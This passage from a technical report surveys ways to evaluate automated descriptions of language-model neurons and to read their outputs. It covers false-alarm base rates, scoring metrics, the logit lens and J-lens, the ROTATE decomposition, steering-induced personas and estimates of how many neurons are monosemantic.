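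| | Neuron fires | Neuron doesn't fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Judge predicts no firing | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 1.9 per cent. If the test contained equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, 95 per cent of them would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct on ordinary text, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The same caution applies to the 95 per cent accuracy of Goodfire's descriptions.

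This matters less in a prompt view, where the display already shows that the neuron fired, so the analyst doesn't need the description to predict it. It matters more to an auditor who uses the description to search a million conversations for places where the neuron fires. The search would return about 950 correct matches and some 50,000 false alarms, so the auditor would do better to run the model and record the activations.

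Testing only on a random sample avoids the artificial balance, but the sample may contain no firings of a rare feature. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of an SAE feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01 per cent of tokens. A random sample of 100 tokens has only about a 1 per cent chance of containing a firing, so a judge who always answered "no" would usually get everything right, however good or bad the description was. The solution is to measure hits on activating texts and false alarms on a large random sample, then combine the two rates using the neuron's actual firing frequency, as in the table above.

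The formula for the score also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of scoring descriptions. It illustrates the problem using six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires on pets.

| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
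| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron activates on pictures of pets, the description "animal" gets a perfect score on recall alone, even though it is too broad. "Dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on precision alone, even though they are too narrow. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Of these descriptions and "pet", only "pet" has a perfect overlap score.

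Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks. One randomly removes half of the labels that mark where the correct concept is present, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other adds labels where the concept is absent, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 measures passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve.

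Correlation passed only on a representative set of inputs, and failed on the mixture of top-activating and random inputs that OpenAI and Choi and colleagues used. Recall on its own also failed. Researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's top exemplars and ask whether the description fits them. An analyst who judges a description by reading it beside its exemplars is doing the same test informally, and is likely to accept descriptions that are too broad.

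Another option is to test descriptions on the whole activation range. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) groups documents into bands by how strongly they activate an SAE feature, with an extra band for documents that don't activate it. The explainer reads ten documents from different bands. A judge then reads 50 documents and predicts the band of each. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual bands. A description that fits only the strongest documents would score poorly because the judge couldn't rank the weaker ones.

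An average score for a whole model can hide poor descriptions of the units an analyst sees most often. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest shares of total activation were harder to interpret. If neurons follow the same pattern, a display that ranks them by activation will tend to put those with the least reliable descriptions at the top.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

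If a neuron responds to several different things, a single phrase describing it may have to be vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) presents a method in which each neuron can have several descriptions. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions from the top exemplars and splits them into separate conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #" and "fires at the start of a comment". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and selects one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each selected condition up to five times, producing eight candidates each time and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

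Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The ranges below are for layer averages.

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

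Rewriting raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain may come from selecting descriptions that happened to fit the scoring texts, because Liu and colleagues don't report using separate texts for the final scores. Choi and colleagues checked for this effect in their own best-of-25 descriptions and found that scores on fresh texts differed by 0.04 on average, which is a large part of the smallest gains here. The experiment also doesn't measure the benefit of using several descriptions, since both versions had the same number. Liu and colleagues compare their method with Choi and colleagues' method through examples but give no scores.

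One of these examples suggests that several descriptions can be less helpful than one. For neuron 12,085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, the older method's description listed US cities, including Corvallis, Fort Collins, Rolla, Pullman and Stillwater, and included the observation that a university often appears nearby. All of these are college towns, so a single idea covers them. *NeuronScope* gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any populated place in the world. These are increasingly broad versions of one meaning rather than three unrelated meanings, and the last is probably much too broad. The number of descriptions is therefore a poor measure of how polysemantic a neuron is.

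Splitting and grouping can also introduce errors. For neuron 8,893 in the same layer, one original description was about words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions them. One final description refers to oddly placed or empty double curly brackets. Some program code does contain these, but the method also uses double curly brackets to highlight activating tokens for GPT-4o, so the explainer may have described the highlighting as if it were part of the text. An analyst who sees a description about unusual punctuation should compare it with the exemplars without highlighting.

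### Tests on newly written text

A corpus may contain few texts that could prove a description wrong. One remedy is to have a language model use the description to write new texts that should activate the neuron, then run those texts through the model under study. Atkinson and Feucht describe an early version called Summarize and Score, from Singh, Hsu and colleagues. Its score is how far the average activation on the new texts exceeds the average on unrelated text, measured in standard deviations.

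Singh and colleagues tested the method on artificial units with known meanings. It recovered the correct description for 88 per cent of them, and for about 67 per cent when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts the method could use. Atkinson and Feucht point out that these texts came from the same dataset as the meanings, which may have made the task easier.

Several later evaluations use similar tests. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), a model writes both activating and neutral examples, and the researchers compare their average activations. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) measures clarity, which depends on how often a newly written text activates a unit more strongly than a random text does. If the new text activates the unit more strongly in 90 per cent of all possible pairs, clarity is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. At 50 per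 cent, the rate expected by chance, clarity is zero.

These tests are good at exposing descriptions that are too broad but bad at exposing ones that are too narrow. If a neuron fires only on "Tuesday" but its description is "days of the week", most of the new sentences will mention other days and fail to activate it. If the neuron fires on every day of the week but its description is "Tuesday", all the new sentences will activate it. *Semantic Regexes* therefore also measures how well a description matches texts already known to activate the unit, and the narrow description would score badly on this measure.

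*Circuit Insights* (2025) sorts scoring methods into four families: simulating activations, having a model judge whether texts match the description, testing on new text, and measuring effects on the output. *FADE* (2025) combines several kinds of test and applies them to published descriptions, including those of Choi and colleagues. The results varied widely because some units were hard to interpret and some descriptions were poor. An analyst should therefore check the description of any neuron important to a conclusion, even if the database's descriptions score well on average.

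This check takes only a few minutes in a tool that accepts new text. For a neuron with the description "days of the week", the analyst could write ten sentences that mention different days and ten similar ones that mention months, times or dates instead. Random sentences would be too easy a comparison, since almost any description about time could tell them apart from sentences about Tuesday. Choi and colleagues learned from early use of Monitor that steering also benefits from descriptions that correctly predict related contexts in which a neuron is *not* relevant.

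The analyst should also include sentences that resemble the prompt being studied. If the neuron fires on "Tuesday" in a short invented sentence but not in a long question about train times, the description is missing something about the context. The description is too narrow if the neuron fires about equally on the days and the near misses, and too broad if the neuron fires on only some of the days.

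### Graphs and patterns instead of prose

Because ordinary language is vague, some researchers instead describe neurons in a form that a program can apply directly. Neuron to Graph, the token-replacement method behind DeepDecipher's search, does this. In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 9 on "York" in "She moved to New York". Replacing "She" with "He" leaves the activation at 9, but replacing "New" with "old" reduces it to 1. The method would therefore keep "New" and "York" and drop the other words.

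The method then tries similar words in place of the important ones. If the neuron also fires on "Jersey" after "New" but not on "shoes", the graph gets a second route, from "New" to "Jersey". After many texts, the graph contains many such routes. A program can follow them to predict activations on new text, then compare its predictions with the real activations. This requires no simulator, so the result doesn't depend on how another model interprets a phrase such as "related to".

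The graph is most useful for neurons that respond to particular words or short phrases. Its routes are easy to check, and they show context that a description might omit, such as the "New" before "York". But a neuron that responds to sarcasm or to the end of an argument would need a huge number of routes, and the graph would still fail on wording it doesn't include. A prose description can cover such cases in a few words if the reader and the simulator interpret those words the same way.

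*Semantic Regexes* offers a compromise by writing descriptions in a structured language. Huang and colleagues had suggested restricting the wording of descriptions to make them less ambiguous, but noted that readers would then need training. They thought an existing formal language, such as a programming language, might be better. For an analyst, a graph or pattern is easier to test when a neuron's exemplars share a few exact words. When the exemplars share only a topic, a prose description with some near misses is likely to be more informative.

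## Reading what a neuron adds to the output

A description such as "days of the week" explains what makes a neuron fire. The neuron's effect on the rest of the model depends on its output vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B is a fixed list of 4,096 numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Analysts therefore use a lens, which *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) loosely defines as anything that turns a model's activations into something people can partly interpret, usually a distribution over tokens. For an output vector, a lens ranks the whole vocabulary from the tokens the neuron makes most likely to those it makes least likely.

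### The logit lens

To score the vocabulary after its last layer, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to a vector from earlier in the model. For a neuron with output vector w, the scores are

W_U w.

The invented neuron from the start of this report had output vector (0.5, 0, −0.2) and activations of 7.86 at "Boston" and −3.52 at "Seattle". Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If we ignore the normalisation, the neuron changes their scores as follows.

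| Token | Row of W_U | Logit lens score | Change at "Boston" | Change at "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | (2, 1, −1) | 1.2 | +9.43 | −4.22 |
| harbour | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | (0.4, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pacific | (−2, 1, 1) | −1.2 | −9.43 | +4.22 |

The neuron promotes "Atlantic" when its activation is positive and "Pacific" when it is negative. An analyst therefore has to read both ends of the ranking and check the activation's sign to see which end applies to a given prompt.

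The logit lens requires no training and no text, but it skips every layer after the neuron's own. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating those layers as the identity, as if they passed the vector on unchanged. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model, because few layers remain and each adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it. But a neuron in layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B has 28 layers after it. Its main role may be to activate a later neuron, which then promotes a word. In that case, the early neuron's output vector has to match what the later neuron reads, and doesn't need to resemble any row of W_U.

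*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that the statistics of the residual stream differ more between two points in a model the more layers separate them. It also reports that the logit lens favours certain tokens whatever the input, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. An analyst can check for favoured tokens by running the lens on twenty random neurons from the same layer. A token that ranks near the top for most of them is weak evidence of what the neuron of interest does.

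### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a lens that takes the later layers into account. The lens uses the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number in the final residual stream changes when the *j*th number at an earlier layer changes slightly.

Because the model is nonlinear, these rates vary between prompts. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever the model is doing in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

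J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t).

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The result is one matrix per layer, with about 16.8 million entries in a model of Llama-3.1-8B's width. Fitting it takes many backward passes, but after that each reading needs only a matrix multiplication. For a neuron in layer ℓ, the J-lens scores are

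W_U J(ℓ) w.

The logit lens is the special case in which J(ℓ) is the identity matrix. To see the difference, suppose the layers after the invented neuron, on average, swap the first two entries of a vector. They turn the output vector (0.5, 0, −0.2) into (0, 0.5, −0.2).

| Token | Logit lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| harbour | 0 | 1.0 |
| the | 0 | −0.2 |
| Pacific | −1.2 | 0.3 |

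The top word changes from "Atlantic" to "harbour", and "Pacific" no longer looks like a word that the neuron suppresses.

Because the average includes later tokens, a word at the top of a J-lens list is not necessarily the model's next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it noticed. When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, the model did not use the word in its answer until the point where it named the thought.

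In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport. "Soccer" ranked highly in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the residual stream with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen such categories, swapping J-lens vectors brought the new word into the model's top five predictions in 88 per cent of trials. Although these experiments used directions in the residual stream, not neurons, they are good evidence that a direction can cause the model to output the words on its J-lens list.

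An older alternative, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to reproduce the model's final predictions. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prompt requires an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead of that step. That makes sense, because training rewards the map for using anything that correlates with the answer, whether or not the vector causes that answer. They found the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for studying a model's internal computation. The logit lens captured much of what the J-lens did, though less reliably, and the two agreed closely in the last several layers.

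The J-lens doesn't fully solve the problem in early layers, as its lists were noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. In the last few layers, they showed little except the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. That would be roughly layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model, although the range may differ between models.

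Part of the noise comes from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt an average that weights every position equally. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and combines these with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad groups. It also changes the backward pass as the R-lens does, an earlier variant meant to read early layers more cleanly. In their tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. The gain may depend on the task, since *U-Space* found that the R-lens did not improve detection of a model's uncertainty in early layers.

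### What a list of words leaves out

Both lenses describe a vector in single tokens. If no single token stands for a concept, the list can show only fragments of it or related ideas. An analyst who sees "Golden", "bridge" and "Francisco" can guess that a neuron promotes the Golden Gate Bridge, but a list for a legal doctrine or a chemical process may be much harder to interpret. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) is one attempt to overcome this limit.

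Some of a model's knowledge also affects its output without appearing as a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model gave a suitable adjective, "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens lists. Such words did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when they asked which part of speech came next. The model must have used the grammatical information in both cases. A neuron that carries such information could therefore be important even if its list is meaningless.

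The vectors that Gurnee and colleagues built for whole concepts give a better idea of how much the lists leave out. They split each vector into a part made from 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance, yet swapping it brought the new word into the top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. The J-lens therefore captures most of what determines the answer the model gives, but very little of everything else. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, cautions that the space made from J-lens vectors is only a hoped-for approximation to what goes on inside the model.

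The averaging can hide effects too. If a neuron raises the score of "bank" in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the others, its average effect on "bank" is zero. A lens also ranks the whole vocabulary, so it produces a top ten for any vector, including a random one. Related words in that list are evidence of a meaningful output, but unrelated words don't rule one out, because the lens may not suit the neuron.

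### One word for two triggers

Despite these limits, output vectors can make a neuron look much simpler than its exemplars do. An analyst who saw only the exemplars of the "John" neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would probably call it polysemantic, because its two triggers, password cracking and the Gospels, share only the word the model should predict next, "John".

Shone and Dunlap note that the neuron's activation is negative whenever its gate is open, meaning that the gate sum is positive and SiLU lets it through. Positive activations occur only when the gate sum is negative, so SiLU usually keeps them small. The neuron therefore promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector. "John" is at the bottom of the vector's ranking of words, and an analyst who read only the top would see words that the neuron hardly ever promotes.

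Shone and Dunlap, from Anthropic's research fellows programme, use this approach to re-examine three reasons for abandoning neurons as units of analysis: that they fire on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They interpret output vectors with the J-lens and test the results by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

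On the first point, they found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the evidence that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the finding concerns what a neuron adds each time it fires. The "John" neuron, for example, has two triggers but adds one concept. A neuron that added both "John" and "volcano" whenever it fired would be evidence against their claim, since later layers would receive an unwanted "volcano" in every sentence about the Gospels.

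If this low figure holds for the neurons on a typical list, an analyst who knows which word a neuron promotes on a prompt will rarely need to worry that it also promotes something unrelated. But the figure depends on where one draws the line between related and unrelated concepts, and a second contribution with no single-token name would be hard to see with the J-lens.

### The same output in other layers

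Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Moving outputs between layers is a good way to test this. For example, if a neuron in layer 20 promotes "John", a researcher can add its output vector to the residual stream at layer 15 or layer 25 instead. The model should still become more likely to say "John" if the layers share a code, whereas the vector would be noise if they used different ones.

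This is compatible with the finding that residual streams become less alike as more layers separate them. A residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far, so its overall statistics can change a great deal even if the direction for "John" stays the same.

A mostly stable code would also explain why the logit lens works as well as it does. If every layer used exactly the same code and later layers only passed vectors on, the logit lens and the J-lens would always agree. They agree only in later layers, which fits a code that is approximately fixed across most layers, with possible exceptions. A mostly stable code also helps analysts compare neurons in different layers. When neurons in layers 18 and 24 have similar output vectors, an analyst can reasonably suspect that they promote the same thing, and can add up their contributions when asking what drove an answer.

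### Facts spread over many neurons

Third, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier research. They also found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They conclude that the model recalls a fact through several paths, each of which a person can interpret.

In an invented example, a model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. One neuron might promote "John", a second "apostle" and a third "Bible". If the first were switched off, the other two could still lead later layers to promote "John". No single neuron stores the fact, but each contributes to it in an understandable way. Under the older view, the fact might be spread across hundreds of neurons, none visibly connected with Gospels or apostles.

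After a wrong answer, an analyst is unlikely to find a single faulty neuron, but reading the output words of all the neurons involved can show how the model reached the answer. For example, if most of the neurons behind a wrong date promote words about a different war, the model has probably confused the two wars. But related words are easy to find in hindsight, especially in lists of ten or twenty tokens. The blind test for exemplars also works here, using word lists from random neurons in the same layers for comparison.

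### Splitting a neuron's weights

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) assume the opposite, that most neurons mix several concepts. Their method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weight vectors into parts called vocabulary channels, each of which should stand for one concept.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If a vector gives ten tokens out of 1,000 a score of 10 and the rest a score of 0, the kurtosis is about 98. High kurtosis means a vector acts strongly on a few tokens and hardly at all on others. Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure on output vectors that earlier researchers had linked to single concepts. The median vector in this group had a higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons from the same layers in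 Llama-2-7B, and 95 per cent in OLMo-7B.

The program finds a channel by starting from the neuron's weight vector and changing its direction until the logit lens scores have high kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original direction. It then masks the tokens that stood out most and searches again, so that the next channel involves other tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues did this 50 times for each weight vector. They studied 100 random neurons from each of layers 18 and 22 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and layers 4 and 18 in Gemma-2-2B-it.

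To test each channel of the gate vector, a language model wrote 40 texts that fit the channel's description and 40 that didn't. The channel counted as "faithful" if the neuron's activations were significantly higher on the texts that fit. To test completeness, a judge read a text that activated the neuron and tried to pick the matching channel description from five. The comparison method used SAE features whose directions were similar to those of the neuron's weights.

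| Layer | Faithful: ROTATE | Faithful: best SAE method | Faithful: random | Complete: ROTATE | Complete: best SAE method | Complete: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.20 |

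ROTATE did better than the SAE features in every case, but 29 to 54 per cent of its channels failed the first test, so an analyst should test even a persuasive channel before relying on it. A simpler method, which split the logit lens ranking into successive groups of top tokens, did no better than chance on Gemma.

For output vectors, Avrahamy and colleagues placed the vector in a prompt where the model had been repeating words, so that the model would put the vector into words too. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised their frequency by 14 to 24 per cent on average, with large variation. This shows that the channels are separable, but the result is partly built into the method, since the researchers removed a direction they had chosen for its effect on those tokens. The model also never receives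 an output vector in this form when it processes ordinary text.

Avrahamy and colleagues extract dozens of channels from each vector and point out that a neuron promotes all its output channels at once whenever it fires. This seems to conflict with Shone and Dunlap, because if each channel were an unrelated concept, neurons would usually add unrelated concepts together. But the channel count can exceed the number of concepts, since the program searches 50 times whether or not the neuron has 50 things to promote, and the masking forces it to use new tokens each time. Several channels might cover similar tokens, such as "John", "Johnny" and "Jean", or have effects too small to matter in any real sentence. ROTATE is therefore better suited to finding what a neuron *might* promote than to counting its separate functions.

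The channels also help to describe what makes a neuron fire. For 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Avrahamy and colleagues combined channels from the gate and up vectors into one description for each pole. A language model then compared these descriptions with those by Choi and colleagues. On moderately strong activations, ranked 100th to 500th in the corpus, it chose ROTATE's descriptions 63 to 69 per cent of the time. Descriptions based on top exemplars are weakest in this range. But every text in the comparison activated the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that such tests favour broad descriptions, and a summary of up to 50 channels is likely to be broad.

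Avrahamy and colleagues call ROTATE data-free because it finds channels without using any text. Describing the channels does require text, since the model that writes the descriptions is given activating excerpts as well as each channel's top 50 tokens. Like the logit lens, ROTATE is weaker in early layers. It beat the random baseline at every depth they tested, but its largest gains were in the middle and late layers.

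### Forcing a neuron's output

A more direct way to learn what an output vector does is to add it to the residual stream and read what the model writes. The Neuron Persona Library did this for every neuron of Qwen3-8B. For each one, the program added

±α × r × w / ‖w‖

to the residual stream after the neuron's layer. Here w / ‖w‖ is the output vector scaled to length 1, r is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, and α is the strength of the push. The program began with α = 1.25. If the reply to "Who are you?" was incoherent, it tried again with 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, and kept the strongest coherent reply. The whole project took 1,891,603 replies, or about two for every neuron and direction.

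Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 34,220 replies as the model taking on another persona and 35,074 as off topic. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when the program processed them in different batches, which slightly alters how numbers are rounded. The clearest personas were more stable. When the Neuron Persona Library reran 580 of them in three batch layouts, 536 (92 per cent) reappeared.

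These results are hard to apply to normal behaviour because the push is so strong. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 100, a neuron's output vector has a length of 1, and its activation never exceeds 5 in ordinary text. The neuron then adds a vector of length 5 at most, while a push with α = 1.25 adds one of length 125, which is 25 times as long. The formula doesn't use the neuron's activations, so the push is equally strong for a neuron that fires strongly and one that barely fires.

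Adding such a large vector to the residual stream also weakens everything else in it. If the original contents have length 100 and the added vector is perpendicular to them with length 125, the total length is √(100² + 125²), or about 160. The next layer normalises this total, which shrinks the original contents to about 62 per cent of their former strength. Some strange replies may therefore come from lost information about the question rather than from the pushed neuron's meaning. A useful control would be to add random vectors of the same length and count how often the model claims to be a person or a virus. The Neuron Persona Library does not include this comparison, so it is unclear how many of the 34,220 personas depend on the particular neuron.

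The J-lens estimates the effect of a tiny change, averaged over many contexts, whereas these pushes show the effect of an enormous change in one context. A neuron's real contributions lie between the two. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's mixture-of-experts neurons on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. This supports testing a neuron at the highest activations it reaches in real text, but not at many times those levels.

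Even a realistic push doesn't show when the neuron fires. "John" could be the output of a neuron for Gospels, for English kings or for the Beatles, and an auditor would draw different conclusions from each. Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The term covers both halves of the neuron, the output vector and the contexts that activate it.

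An analyst can connect the two halves by going back to the exemplars. If the J-lens puts "John" at the end of the ranking that matches the neuron's sign, "John" should often be among the model's likely next words where the neuron fires, or appear soon afterwards. If this rarely happens, the word may reflect a side effect or a fault in the lens. The analyst can also test the neuron's effect directly by raising its activation on prompts where it already fires, but no further than the highest value found in the corpus. A change that appears only far above that value shows what the output vector can do to the model, but doesn't explain any answer the model gave without the intervention.

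## Deciding whether a neuron has one job or several

Most neuron pages give one short description of a neuron, or one for each pole. If the neuron does several unrelated things, that description will be wrong for some prompts, so an analyst needs to know how common such neurons are. Published estimates differ widely. Researchers on two projects in 2023 could make sense of almost no neurons, whereas Cammarata estimated in October 2026 that about nine poles in ten have one main job.

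### The estimates of 2023 and 2026

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), researchers at Anthropic used a rubric to rate the neurons of a small one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI's project on GPT-2 XL, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. GPT-4's descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for 5,203 of the 307,200 neurons, also about 1.7 per cent.

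The OpenAI figure depended on the tools as well as the neurons, so better tools could raise it without any change in the neurons.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent had two related jobs, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but calls the paper an informal essay and a working hypothesis.

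The shares of interpretable neurons reported three years apart, 1.7 and 90 per cent, are not directly comparable. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the essay, points out that the two projects used different models, tools and standards, and that the result also depends on how a single function is defined.

The new figure counts poles rather than neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81 per cent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9). Some of those neurons will have one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative, so they would still count as polysemantic if the unit is the whole neuron. Gerstner and Schütze distinguish four sign combinations, so they would get a different total.

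Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the counting rule, and thinks a single score isn't very important. The essay includes a rough number because early reviewers felt lost without one. In the sets that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 per cent of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small and included only strong activations.

### One neuron counted in different ways

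Suppose an analyst runs a million tokens through a model and records every activation above 0.5 for the positive pole of an invented neuron. The firings fall into six groups. The last column gives the average rise in the log-probability of the promoted word, so a value of 1 means the neuron makes the word about 2.7 times as likely.

| Subject of the text | Typical activation | Firings | Word promoted | Average effect |
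|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planet nearest the Sun | 9 | 40 | Mercury | 1 |
| The liquid metal in old thermometers | 8 | 30 | Mercury | 1 |
| The lead singer of Queen | 7 | 20 | Mercury | 1 |
| Other planets | 4 | 200 | orbit | 0.02 |
| Other metals | 3 | 300 | alloy | 0.02 |
| Cooking times in recipes | 1 | 2,000 | none | 0 |

To count a neuron's jobs, the analyst has to decide how weak an activation can be and still be included. The analyst also has to decide whether "the planet nearest the Sun" and "other planets" are separate concepts or both part of astronomy, and whether to group activations by the texts that cause them or by the words they promote.

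| Lowest activation counted | Jobs by narrow topic | Jobs by broad subject | Jobs by word promoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |

The neuron has anywhere from one job to six, and none of these counts involves a mistake about what it does.

To identify a neuron's *main* job, the analyst must also choose whether to compare total effect or number of firings. If the analyst multiplies the number of firings in each group by their average effect, "Mercury" accounts for 90 of a total of 100 and is the main job by a wide margin. But the "Mercury" groups make up only 3.5 per cent of the firings. Someone who sampled firings at random would see recipes 77 per cent of the time and might decide that the neuron was about cooking.

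The best rule depends on what the analyst wants to do. Grouping firings by the word they promote makes sense for explaining why a model answered "Mercury". An auditor using the neuron to find conversations about astronomy should group them by the subject of the text instead, because even with a threshold of 6, 50 of the 90 firings would be false alarms from text about thermometers or the band Queen.

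### Related offshoots or superposition

Cammarata thinks the reason different things share a neuron matters more than exactly how many do. If the reason is superposition, the combinations are largely arbitrary, and a researcher has to separate them with a second model, such as an SAE, before studying anything else.

Cammarata proposes instead that during training a neuron adds related things to what it already detects, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. If most mixtures form this way, an analyst can make sense of them by finding the links between their parts. Weak activations often come from these additions. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump.

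Much of the evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network with the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One of these neurons responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. As DeepTech深科技 explains, Cammarata found that it detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. Fox faces and some rising flames and jets of water also activate it, while soft, rounded shapes tend to suppress it. Almost any two things have something in common if one looks for it afterwards, but these extra cases make the V-shape description much harder to dismiss as hindsight.

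Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first introduced researchers to superposition. In 2019, Chris Olah and Cammarata found a car feature that seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, another Chinese article on the essay, explains that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. The network's training data contained many more dogs than cars, so the images researchers generated to activate these neurons looked like dogs.

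In another experiment, Cammarata reduced one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons responded to broader versions of the shapes the original neurons detected. For example, a single neuron for curves and loops replaced about ten detectors for curves at different angles. If a lack of space causes superposition, the ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things instead.

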